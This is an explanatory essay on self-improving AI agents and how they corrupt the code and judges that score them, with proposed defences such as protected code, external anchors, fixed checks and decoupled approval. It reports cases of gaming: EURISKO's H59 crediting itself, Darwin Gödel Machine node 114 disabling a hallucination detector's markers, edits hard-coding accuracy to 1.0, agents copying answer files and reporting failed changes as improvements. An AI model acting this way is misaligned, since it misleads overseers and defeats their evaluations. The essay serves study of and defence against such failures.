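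He and colleagues classify this as an external reward, although the model checks its own solutions. The model can check a sum by working it out again, which it can't do with a summary, and the result doesn't depend on how confident it was in the solution. It still has to do the check properly. A version trained to follow instructions improved from about 60% to over 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base model improved with only one.

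## Agents that rewrite the code that scores them

The models in the previous section changed their own judgments as a side effect of training. A program that edits its own code can corrupt its evaluation without any training, as EURISKO did. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed EURISKO in the late 1970s and early 1980s to search for new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb, in fields ranging from number theory to war games. *A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts* (1983) describes how the program rated what it found.

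In EURISKO, Lenat's program, every concept and heuristic had a worth between 0 and 1,000. The program's fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982 in a game about designing space fleets. Energy guns in that game started with a worth of 500 but fell to 100, because simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to be immune to them. A heuristic's worth depended more on records, such as which discoveries it had contributed to. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, each concept had an entry for its creator. At first every entry named Lenat, but more and more came to name the heuristic that had produced the concept.

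One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, soon reached a worth of 999, and Lenat could not at first see why. Whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so its worth reflected how well the rest of the program was doing. This was input tampering, since H59 falsified the records behind the evaluation but left the evaluation itself unchanged. EURISKO produced many variations on its rules and favoured those with high worth, so a rule could look like the best one by collecting credit, without any desire for it.

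Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent, because the heuristics could edit all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not modify it. Another heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic that the machine had created, and by luck it was one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

### How current agents improve themselves

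Most current self-improving agents use a language model to edit a harness. Systems differ in the details, but the basic loop has four steps:

1. A language model reads the harness and the logs of its previous attempts, and edits the harness.
2. The edited version attempts a set of tasks.
3. A grader scores the results.
4. The system records the scores and chooses which versions to build on.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is the best-known example. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine had to prove that a change to its code would improve it, which is rarely possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system keeps an archive of programming agents. To write the next version, it usually picks an agent that scores well and has few descendants. The underlying language model stays the same. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%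 of the problems in a sample from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, compared with 20% for the first agent.

Much of this gain was probably real. The agent also scored 28.9% on a second programming benchmark that was not used to select it, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. If edits had only inflated the SWE-bench score, the score on the second benchmark should not have doubled.

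An agent can affect its score at any step of the loop, by changing how it attempts the tasks, what the logs contain, how the grader reads them, which number the system saves or which version survives. Zhang and colleagues prevented the agents from changing the archive or the choice of parents, much as Lenat had protected part of EURISKO. But their ethics statement lists "evaluation harnesses" among the things self-improvement could change, and the agents could certainly edit the code that wrote their own logs.

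HyperAgents can also edit the procedure that proposes edits, and *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can train the language model as well as edit its harness. On a test of classifying Chinese criminal charges, editing the harness raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, and training raised it to 70.1%. The training rewards came from the same test cases as the reported accuracy, so the 70.1% figure may overstate how well the system would do on new cases. This is an ordinary Goodhart problem, which can arise even if no agent changes the grader.

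### A perfect score without a repair

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use their system to fix a fault in the agents. When its input became very long, the language model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call, including invented results, without running the tool. Sakana AI, a company that took part in the research, describes in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* an agent that wrote a fake log showing that all its tests had passed. The log became part of the agent's input, and the agent carried on as if its code had passed the tests.

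The researchers scored each new agent on three programming tasks. An agent could earn up to 1 point per task for avoiding invented tool use. If it avoided this completely, it could earn up to another point for using tools in all its calls to the language model. To detect invented tool use, the harness added markers to its record whenever a tool ran. If a marker appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool record.

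In a run of 150 rounds, one agent, node 96, scored 1.67 out of 2 with changes that addressed the fault, such as removing invented tool results from the output. Another, node 114, scored 2 after only two rounds of changes in its lineage. It had replaced the marked records with a different format, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone. The detector found no markers and so reported no invented results, but the fault remained.

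This is another case of input tampering. The detector's code still worked as written, but it could no longer distinguish an agent that invented results from one that didn't. Hiding the detector from the agents had not prevented this, although Zhang and colleagues found that such cheating was more frequent when they left the detector visible. The comments in the changed code describe an ordinary tidying of the log format, so the edit alone doesn't establish that the model was trying to deceive the detector. Whatever the model's intent, a system that keeps the highest scorer would prefer node 114 to node 96. The researchers caught the problem because the archive preserved every change for them to read.

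Trying more edits doesn't correct for a faulty evaluator. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, analyse a population that must choose between two actions. The first succeeds with probability p, and the population grows fastest if it takes that action with the same probability. If p rises from 0.4 to 0.6, agents that still take the first action 40% of the time lose 0.081 per generation in expected logarithmic growth. A faulty evaluator that steers them towards 50% reduces the loss to 0.020 but never eliminates it, while one that steers them towards 30% raises it to 0.192. Lo and Zhao prove that generating more variants per generation gets the agents to the evaluator's target faster but doesn't move the target.

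They cite node 114 as an example, but their evaluator is fixed, and node 114 changed what its evaluator could detect. When an agent can do this, more search creates an additional risk. If each edit had an independent 1% chance of disabling a check, there would be a 78% chance that at least one of 150 edits did so, and selection by score would then favour that edit.

### From tampering once to inheriting it

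A language model had already edited its own reward code, though very rarely, in the Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier (Denison et al., *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, 2024). The experiment showed that a model could generalise from milder cheating, such as flattery, to changing its reward, but only after training that encouraged the milder cheating.

Later studies looked for cheating in more ordinary programming work. For example, SpecBench (2026) compared agents' results on visible tests with their results on hidden ones. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) reports that the gap grew steeply with the length of the task. These studies mostly examined whether an agent cheated on a given task.

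*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* examines the published records of five systems for harmful edits that later versions can inherit. It defines harness tampering as a change that makes the agent appear better without making it more capable, or that breaks an integrity rule, such as a limit on access. In the opening example, two lines among many useful edits replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the system saves it.

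The audit classifies each case in two ways. One is the function in which the failure occurs:

- Execution: running a version of the agent.
- Evaluation: turning its results into scores.
- Selection: choosing which versions to keep.
- Recording: saving scores, versions and decisions.
- Propagation: passing code, records or memory to later rounds.

The other is which of seven obligations the edit violates: measurements must measure what they are supposed to, records must match what happened, computations and decisions must follow the required procedure, actions must stay within their permissions, protected files must remain intact, results must be credited to their true source, and nothing required may be missing. The false accuracy of 1.0 is a recording failure because the record doesn't match the result. H59's false claims of discovery would also be recording failures, but they would violate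 the obligation to credit the true source.

To test possible auditors, the researchers had a language model insert pairs of edits into real harness changes. Both edits in a pair were in the same place and appeared to serve the same purpose, but only one violated an obligation. When the auditors had to find the violations themselves, GPT-5.6 Luna found 74.9% of them and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 86.7% but wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless edits and cost about thirty times as much. The researchers chose Luna for the main audit.

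| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Notable function | Average findings in the final best agent's ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Execution, 42% | Not traceable |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | Evaluation, 59% | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | Recording, 30% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | Execution, 41% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | Evaluation, 38% | 0.3 |

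ADAS designs new agents using an archive of earlier ones, and AFlow searches for better sequences of steps for a language model to follow. ScientistOne, which automates research, doesn't rewrite its own harness, but its agents can change their workspaces.

### How much of this is tampering with scores?

Many of the audit's findings concern records, permissions or missing components, so the percentages in the first column, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's 63.1%, are not the share of changes that inflated scores. The classification does not depend on the model's intentions or on whether the edit helped the agent, so the audit does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' statement that they found no evidence of malicious behaviour in their agents. The audit covered only each system's main runs, so its findings probably do not include node 114, which came from a side experiment.

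Evaluation accounts for about 250 of the 425 findings in HyperAgents and 8 of the 21 in AFlow. These counts omit some edits that affect scores, because a false score saved to disk belongs under recording. The counts are also uncertain because Luna was much better at spotting bad edits than at classifying them. It identified the correct function for 40.2% of the planted violations and the correct obligation for 46.0%, with missed violations counted as errors. Among the violations it found, it identified the correct function only slightly more than half the time.

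The overall rates are uncertain too. An iteration can contain many harmless edits, each of which might trigger a false finding. If each of ten harmless edits had an independent 6.3% chance of doing so, 48% of clean iterations would have at least one false finding. Real harmless edits probably trigger fewer, because the researchers designed the planted ones to resemble violations. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted violations, which would make the reported rates too low. We therefore can't simply use the error rates from the test to correct the rates in the table. The large difference between HyperAgents and AFlow is more informative than either exact percentage.

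In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations survived selection by score and remained in the final best agent after 80 to 100 iterations. This doesn't show that they helped the agent win, because at 1.18 findings per iteration, an ancestry of three typical changes would contain about 3.5 findings by chance. To show that selection favoured tampering, the researchers would have to compare the rate of findings in the winners' ancestry with the rate in other lines of descent.

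### Judging progress without touching the score

An agent's evaluation can also be uninformative when the agent has no access to the code that scores it. Park and Choi asked an agent to increase sign-ups on a website. A simulator calculated the true number from features such as the length of the text and the number of steps in the form. The simulator ran on a separate network that the agent could not reach. In each cycle the agent proposed a change, and one of three evaluators decided whether to keep it:

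- The agent's own report, which the system accepted if the agent had changed the site and explained why.
- A stronger language model, which read the new files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, but could not see the simulator's results.
- The simulator, which accepted only changes that increased sign-ups.

Each evaluator handled three runs of six cycles. In all 54 cycles, the agent described its change as an improvement, but 56% of the changes failed to increase sign-ups, so its reports gave no information about whether a change had worked.

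In one run, the agent reported six improvements in a row. The first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 by shortening the form and making the page clearer. The next three added testimonials and other plausible features, and sign-ups fell to 91. Across the three runs that relied on the agent's reports, sign-ups reached an average peak of 95.0 but ended at an average of 76.7.

The stronger model did only slightly better. It had instructions to reject changes by default and a warning that decorative additions could reduce sign-ups, but it still accepted 4 of the 10 harmful changes and rejected 3 of the 8 helpful ones. Its verdicts therefore provided only about 0.04 bits of information per cycle about whether a change had helped, out of a possible 0.99. With 18 cycles, this is hard to distinguish from chance. Sign-ups ended at an average of 86.7, compared with 113.0 when the simulator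 decided.

Park and Choi attribute the difference to what the evaluator can see. To test this, they gave the agent a second task with five explicit requirements, such as including an email field and using between 40 and 80 words. The stronger model could check these by reading the page, and it accepted no unproductive changes. The agent's own reports were still useless, because half of the changes the system accepted based on them made no progress. This fits the limit on self-computed scores described earlier, because on the first task the evaluator couldn't tell from the page how users would respond to it.

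The simulator still helped when the agent learned only whether its change had been accepted, without detailed feedback. Sign-ups averaged 110.0 in this condition. Blocking harmful changes seems to have mattered more than helping the agent design better ones, though three runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect of feedback.

The size of these effects depends on the simulator, which the researchers designed, and they tested only one agent model. They also changed their main measure after drafting the plan. The draft defined an error as accepting a change with exactly zero effect. By that definition, the three evaluators made no errors on the sign-up task, because every bad change they accepted reduced sign-ups. Including harmful changes is sensible, but the late revision makes the result exploratory.

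Even an evaluation that the agent can't modify may reward the wrong thing. The simulator didn't measure everything a website owner would want. In one cycle, the agent removed a step that verified email addresses. The stronger model rejected the change because it would let in unverified users, but the simulator scored it as an improvement of 7 sign-ups.

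## Tests and outside evidence that keep an evaluation informative

In the website experiment, choosing which changes to keep worked better with a simulator that the agent could not reach than with the agent's own reports. But no automatic test can accept a change to a system if, and only if, it makes the system truly better, even if the designer can state exactly what "better" means. Such a test would have to reject "return 1" and every subtler corruption of an evaluation without ever blocking progress.

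### A program that is good only if rejected

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that a test cannot be both sound and complete if it is a computer program that always finishes. The test reads the code of the current system and of a proposed replacement, then accepts or rejects the replacement. It is sound if every change it accepts is an improvement, and complete if it accepts every improvement.

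The proof needs only a very simple true score. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Suppose that a sound and complete test exists, and that the current program, p, outputs 0 and so scores 0. Someone then proposes a program q that works as follows:

1. It obtains a copy of its own code.
2. It runs the test on p and q.
3. It outputs 0 if the test accepts q, and 1 if the test rejects q.

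The first step is possible because Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist. Since the test always finishes, q does too. If the test accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no better than p, so the test isn't sound. If the test rejects q, then q scores 1 and is better than p, so the test isn't complete.

The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some programs can score higher than others. A chess-playing version of q would run the test on itself and play to win only if the test rejected it. Moser and colleagues also supply the proof in Lean, which lets a computer check every step.

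The test fails because the candidate can base its behaviour on the verdict. This differs from the usual Goodhart failure because the test is meant to measure the true score, not a proxy. A real system could do something similar without a copy of the test, by learning to predict the verdicts from earlier acceptances and rejections or from a reviewer's comments.

The problem remains even if the test only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals that contains one, and can read the code that generates the list. Moser and colleagues construct a list whose first program outputs 0 if the test picks it and 1 otherwise. The rest of the list is endless copies of p. Picking the first program makes it worthless, picking a copy of p gains nothing, and picking neither misses an improvement.

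The theorem also applies to a test that tosses coins, even if the test may be wrong up to a third of the time. If such a test existed, an ordinary program could go through all its possible sequences of coin tosses, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept whenever that was at least one half. That program would always be right, which the theorem rules out. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for anyone to write the program that defeats it, but such a program still exists. The theorem doesn't cover a test that consults a person, because the proof requires the whole test to be a program.

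### Cautious tests and limited ones

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, since a test that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Soundness matters more to a designer who fears an empty evaluation, because one bad change to the evaluation can spoil every later decision, while missing an improvement only slows progress somewhat.

A more useful sound test accepts a change only with a proof that the change is an improvement, as in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Moser and colleagues show that such a test must miss infinitely many real improvements. For example, proving that program q is better than program p may require proving that p will never output 1, and no amount of watching p run can prove that. The designer also has to define the true score precisely enough to prove things about it, which is possible for winning at chess but hardly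 for writing a good summary.

The other solution is to limit what the test must determine. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the system considers a limited number of proposals, with a time limit for generating each one. The test can then run every proposal and return the first that beats the current program. The trick behind q no longer works, because q would have to run a test that itself runs candidates for up to T steps. It would exceed its own time limit and score 0.

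This test never accepts a false improvement and never misses a real one among the proposals it considers, but only as measured by the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises that score and lowers the true one. With ten tasks, it looks like this:

| Round | Solved quickly | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
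| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes the program fast at one more task and unable to do another. By round 5, the measured score is accurate, since the program gets credit for exactly the five tasks it solves. But even without any tampering, the system has lost half its original ability.

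A longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues suggest using a short limit in each round and occasionally checking with a longer one. The designer would also have to keep earlier versions for comparison, because the program in round 5 scores 5 under any limit. Researchers do not yet know how fast such losses can grow when the proposals adapt to the schedule of longer checks.

### Replacing a judge without emptying it

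Many tasks have no benchmark, so a language model has to judge the system's work. The system may learn to satisfy that judge without getting better at the task, so the judge eventually needs to be replaced. If the system chose whichever new judge gave it the highest scores, it would choose the most lenient one.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, avoid this by using a judge to score the agents and scoring the judge itself against an anchor. An anchor is outside evidence that the system cannot change, used to check its evaluation function. "Red Queen" refers to the idea in biology that species must keep evolving because their competitors do.

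Each version of the system is a collection of code that includes agents for a task, such as programming, and judges, such as a code reviewer. A language model edits both, and the only code it can't change is the code that runs the search and calculates the scores.

The search runs in periods, and in each one a single frozen judge scores all the agents, so their scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the search produces candidate judges and tests them on held-out examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected, or mathematical proofs with human grades. At the end of the period, a candidate replaces the frozen judge only if it did better on these examples. The system then erases every score that depended on the old judge.

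When the system replaces a judge, it erases the old judge's scores because they can't be fairly compared with the new judge's. Suppose the old judge accepted 95% of one agent's work and a stricter new judge accepts 40% of another's. If both figures stayed in the records, the first agent would look far better, though the difference might come entirely from the judges. In a run that kept the old scores, the ranking of the agents hardly changed after a judge was replaced. Outdated scores accumulated, and the system eventually stopped replacing judges.

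A balanced anchor also keeps out trivial objectives. People had accepted exactly half of the papers in one anchor, so a judge that accepted everything would be right half the time and would lose to any judge that was clearly better than chance.

### How much a replacement can lose

Let Q be the share of the anchor's examples that a judge gets right. If the system measured Q exactly, Q would rise with every replacement. In practice it has only an estimate, b, and we can suppose that every estimate is within η of the true value. Since the new judge must have the higher estimate,

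Q(new) ≥ b(new) − η ≥ b(old) − η ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

One replacement can therefore lower the judge's quality by at most 2η. With η at 0.03, the replacement for a judge that is right 80% of the time could be right only 74% of the time. After five such worst-case replacements, accuracy would fall to 50%, which is chance level on a balanced anchor.

However, the losses add up only if the system repeatedly overrates a judge when promoting it and then underrates the same judge at the next comparison. If every judge kept its original estimate, the estimates could only rise from one judge to the next, so the total loss over any number of replacements would be at most 2η. The Red Queen system does update its estimates, but by collecting more evidence, which should also shrink η.

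To avoid promoting a judge that was just lucky, the system compares judges by the 5th percentile of a probability distribution over each one's accuracy. A judge that got 5 out of 5 examples right scores 0.61, while one that got 95 out of 100 right scores about 0.90, so the system prefers the judge with the longer record. The guarantee is weak when evidence is scarce, because this deliberately low estimate can then be far from the judge's true accuracy.

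### Did better judges produce better agents?

Iacob and colleagues' main result is on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. Their programming agent passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a similar search without a changing judge. Both used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. With only 28 held-out tasks, the difference is 23 tasks against 21, which could easily be chance. On Polyglot, a larger benchmark, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three tasks out of 166.

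It's also doubtful that the judges' verdicts caused the improvement on DeepSWE. The search produced its best programming agent after replacing the code reviewer three times. The first three reviewers it promoted accepted 40 of the 41 failing patches they saw and about 95% of the passing ones, so their verdicts barely depended on whether a patch passed. Their cautious scores on the anchor were only about 0.2. A reviewer that accepted everything would score well above that if tested on many examples, which suggests that the system promoted these reviewers on very little evidence.

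Another explanation, from Iacob and colleagues, is that most accepted edits changed code that the programming agent and the reviewer shared, so work on one could improve the other.

The final reviewer was more accurate than its predecessors on patches that an earlier reviewer had also judged, scoring 64% compared with 52% when passing and failing patches were weighted equally. It accepted far fewer of the failing patches (19%, compared with 85%), but also fewer of the passing ones (47%, compared with 89%).

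A smaller experiment on writing scientific papers provides the clearest case for replacing judges. A fixed reviewer eventually accepted all 75 of the writing agent's validation papers, so its decisions no longer distinguished between them. Replacing the reviewer raised reviewer accuracy on the anchor from about 78% to 91%. Even then, the reviewers accepted around 90% of the papers, so the agent was close to saturating the new judge too.

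The same domain provided a test of self-preference, the tendency of language models to favour text written by language models. A reviewer from the search that kept its judges fixed accepted 45% of human papers but 64% to 86% of AI-written ones, depending on the writer. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that a reviewer had accepted before it was replaced, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of papers by the writers from its own search.

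This correction lowered the reviewer's accuracy on human-written papers to 80%, from 84% for the reviewer it replaced. The best reviewer from the other search scored 88%. The new reviewer also accepted only 10% of the papers by the other search's writer, so it did not treat all AI-written work alike. More fundamentally, no human had judged the AI-written papers. The method assumes that a reviewer should reject all the AI-written papers its predecessor accepted, and equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good.

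### When the anchor is narrow or wrong

Goodhart's law also applies to an anchor. When a system chooses judges by their scores on it, the winner's score tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose a search produces 50 reviewers, each of which would be right about 80% of the time on new papers, and tests them on the same 100 papers. By luck alone, the best would probably get about 89 right. The system would promote it, but its real accuracy would still be about 80%. A separate test set can expose the exaggeration, as long as nobody uses it to choose between judges.

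Iacob and colleagues also acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor lets the judges drift, and that even a good one keeps them accurate only on the kind of question it contains. Their anchor for papers records the decisions of human reviewers, who make mistakes too.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes such problems in systems that reviewed contracts and code. It is one engineer's account, with small test sets and no public software, so it is better evidence that certain failures happen than of how often they do. In one project, the team tuned a code-quality judge until it exactly matched the reference score for 80% of a 15-item subset, but it matched only 51.9% on the full set of 54 items. A model had produced 39 of the 54 reference scores, so even the full set did not test the judge purely against human scores.

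In another case, a software fault reversed some human labels, so that a contract without the required tax clauses counted as compliant. When the agent correctly reported the omission, the evaluation marked this as an error. An automatic optimiser then removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions to raise its score. The labels were an anchor outside the agent's control, but because some were wrong, optimising against them made the agent wrong too.

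In the case closest to "return 1", a language model was rewriting a judge's instructions to bring its scores, from 1 to 5, closer to the reference scores. The model replaced the entire marking scheme with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so another part of the program filled in a score of 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the judge with the placeholder instructions.

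A trivial objective can therefore win even when the anchor is accurate, if the comparison uses the wrong statistic. Suppose people give four programs scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4. A judge that gives 3, 4, 4 and 5 ranks them perfectly but has an average error of 1, which subtracting one point from each score would remove. A judge that gives 3 to everything has an average error of only 0.5, but it is useless because it can't distinguish better programs from worse ones. A designer would have caught the problem by also checking whether the judge's scores varied.

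### A small supply of outside answers

Checking everything against an anchor is often too expensive, so it matters how little outside evidence is enough. Gupta and Joshi use a quantity called Youden's index to describe how much a checker tells a model in training:

J = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of right answers rejected.

When rewards are 0 or 1, J is the average reward for right answers minus the average reward for wrong ones. A perfect checker has a J of 1. A checker that approves everything gives right and wrong answers the same reward, so its J is 0.

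A model can learn from a checker with a low J if the checker's errors are random. In one study in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives a J of 0.2. A Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. However, a Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous, even if they are rare at first. In another study, a model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% because the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python". When the checker had milder faults that only held back progress, using a perfect checker at every tenth step was enough for the model to recover eventually. Preventing a collapse took a perfect check at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

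The results are more encouraging for models that train on their own majority votes. One study obtained correct answers for 20% of the problems. This prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. The reason may be that many problems don't need a label, because the vote is already right or its errors cancel out. Outside answers help most where the model's votes agree on a wrong answer.

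A proof checker can replace human labels in mathematics. In one method, the model votes on an answer, and Lean checks a formal proof of the winner before the vote can count. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training on correct answers. The model's reward came from its own answers and votes, and the outside contribution was a fixed set of logical rules.

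It is very hard to get Lean, a proof checker, to accept an invalid proof. However, Lean checks only a formal statement that a program has translated from the original problem. If the translation is wrong, a valid proof may support the wrong answer. In one study, 84.5% of the answers that passed the proof check were correct. An audit of five collections of formal problems found many statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove. Proof checkers are also of little use for judging essays or business decisions, which have no agreed formal statement.

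A much less accurate checker can help if the system uses it to weight answers rather than exclude them. One study gave extra weight in the vote to answers that a software tool had confirmed, even though only 25% to 39% of its confirmations were correct. Training results were better than with ordinary voting for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding all unconfirmed answers made results worse.

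### Fixed checks above a model's opinion

Wahi addresses unreliable judges by letting simple, fixed rules overrule them. One model diagnoses an agent's mistakes, a second drafts changes to its instructions, and a third judges the draft. None of the three can apply the changes. Before the judge sees a draft, fixed checks reject it if it contains too many edits, tells the agent to read files, or alters the required answer format. The judge cannot reverse a rejection. If the draft passes and the judge approves it, the system applies it, tests the agent again, and undoes the change if the pass rate has fallen.

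In about fifty rounds, the system recorded 13 rejections or reversals. Six were changes that the model judge had approved but that made the agent worse when tested, in one case lowering its pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Testing the changes evidently revealed harm that the judge had missed when reading them. The count of 13 slightly overstates what the fixed checks caught, because it includes the judge with the deleted marking scheme, which Wahi says elsewhere was caught by a person.

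Wahi's experience also suggests that firm constraints work better than advice. Rewriting the code-quality judge's instructions four times did not improve its agreement with the reference scores. Requiring it to write its reasoning before its score, with no change to the marking scheme, raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. These results come from a single series of runs with one family of models, so they need repeating.

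One of 47 contract tests accidentally required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest reading of the contract would do. Some agents still passed all 47 tests by copying from saved answer files they had found. In a sealed environment, the pass rate was 68.1%. Wahi now includes impossible tests on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. This can reveal cheating by a method that nobody foresaw, but an agent that recognised the impossible test could fail it deliberately.

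Fixed checks can't be persuaded the way model judges can, but they catch only what their designers thought of. An instruction to read files would pass if it were phrased in an unexpected way. Wahi also admits that the remaining model judge can be gamed. The model that drafts changes gets up to three attempts and has access to the earlier objections, so a third draft may be better or may just suit that judge better.

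### How often to refresh a judge

A designer who relies on a model judge also has to decide how long to keep it. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) treats each training step as a move in the space of the system's parameters. The judge's scores push the parameters, and the judge's alignment, ρ, measures how much of that push, on average, is in the direction that would improve true performance. It is 1 if all of the push is useful and 0 if none of it is.

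Two kinds of noise disturb each step, one from the random choice of answers and one from the judge's errors. In Chojecki's analysis, the system can count on improving only if ρ stays above a threshold of roughly

s × L × (answer noise + judging noise) / (2g²),

where s is the size of the training steps, L is a limit on how sharply true performance can curve, and g is the steepness of the best possible improvement. Larger steps and noisier judges raise the threshold. It also rises near the peak of performance, where g is small.

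Chojecki then assumes that alignment, ρ, falls in proportion to the distance the parameters travel, because the system increasingly finds answers that the judge scores higher but that are no better. Suppose ρ starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.01 per unit of distance, each step covers one unit, and the threshold is 0.1. Alignment then reaches the threshold after 80 steps. If the designer doubles the step size, the threshold rises to 0.2 and each step covers two units, so alignment reaches it after only 35 steps. The designer has to refresh the judge before then with new human data, a stronger model or a better checker.

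Chojecki presents the decay rule as a rough model and doesn't fit it to data. A real judge might stay useful for a long time and then fail suddenly, as some of the majority-vote rewards did. Still, the model gives a good reason to doubt the schedule of the Red Queen system, which checks for a better judge whenever the number of evaluations has doubled. This keeps the number of checks low, but each period between checks is as long as the whole search before it. If judges lose their usefulness at a steady rate, these periods will eventually be too long for a judge to stay useful until the next check.

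Adding more judges is a cheaper alternative, though it reduces only the errors that judges make independently. Chojecki proves that averaging judges with independent errors divides the judging noise by their number, so nine judges would cut it to a ninth. But real judges make similar mistakes. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading models were worth only about two independent votes. A preference that all the judges share would remain in the average however many the designer added.

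### Asking about one action while taking another

All these methods protect or renew the source of the evidence. An older proposal, which Jonathan Uesato and colleagues called decoupled approval in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), assumes that the agent may be able to corrupt any feedback it receives, and changes which action the feedback is about. At each step, the agent chooses one action to carry out and independently chooses another to ask its supervisor about. The supervisor's approval affects only how likely the agent is to choose the action it asked about in future.

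Suppose a chess agent can either make a good move, which deserves an approval of 0.6, or tamper with the approval channel, which deserves 0. Tampering changes any approval received at that step to 1. If the agent requests approval for the action it takes, it receives 1 for tampering and 0.6 for the good move, so training favours tampering.

Now suppose the agent makes the two choices separately, each with a 50% chance of either action. Half the time it tampers, and the approval is 1 whichever action it asked about. Otherwise the approval is accurate. On average, the good move gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and tampering gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Training now favours the good move, even though half the feedback is corrupt. The corrupted steps add the same 0.5 to both averages, so they can't change which action scores higher, although they halve the gap from 0.6 to 0.3.

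Decoupled approval resembles the decoupled feedback that Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues had studied three years earlier, in which an agent could learn about a corrupt state while in another state. Decoupled approval changes only how the training process collects feedback, whereas current-reward optimisation changes how an agent plans.

The method still needs some accurate feedback, because if the agent tampered at every step, both averages would be 1 and training would have no direction. The method also assumes that tampering affects all answers equally. An agent that could persuade its supervisor to approve of tampering in particular would corrupt the comparison, regardless of which action it was taking. The supervisor also has to judge each action in advance, including its long-term effects, so decoupled approval can't make up for a supervisor who doesn't know which chess moves are good.
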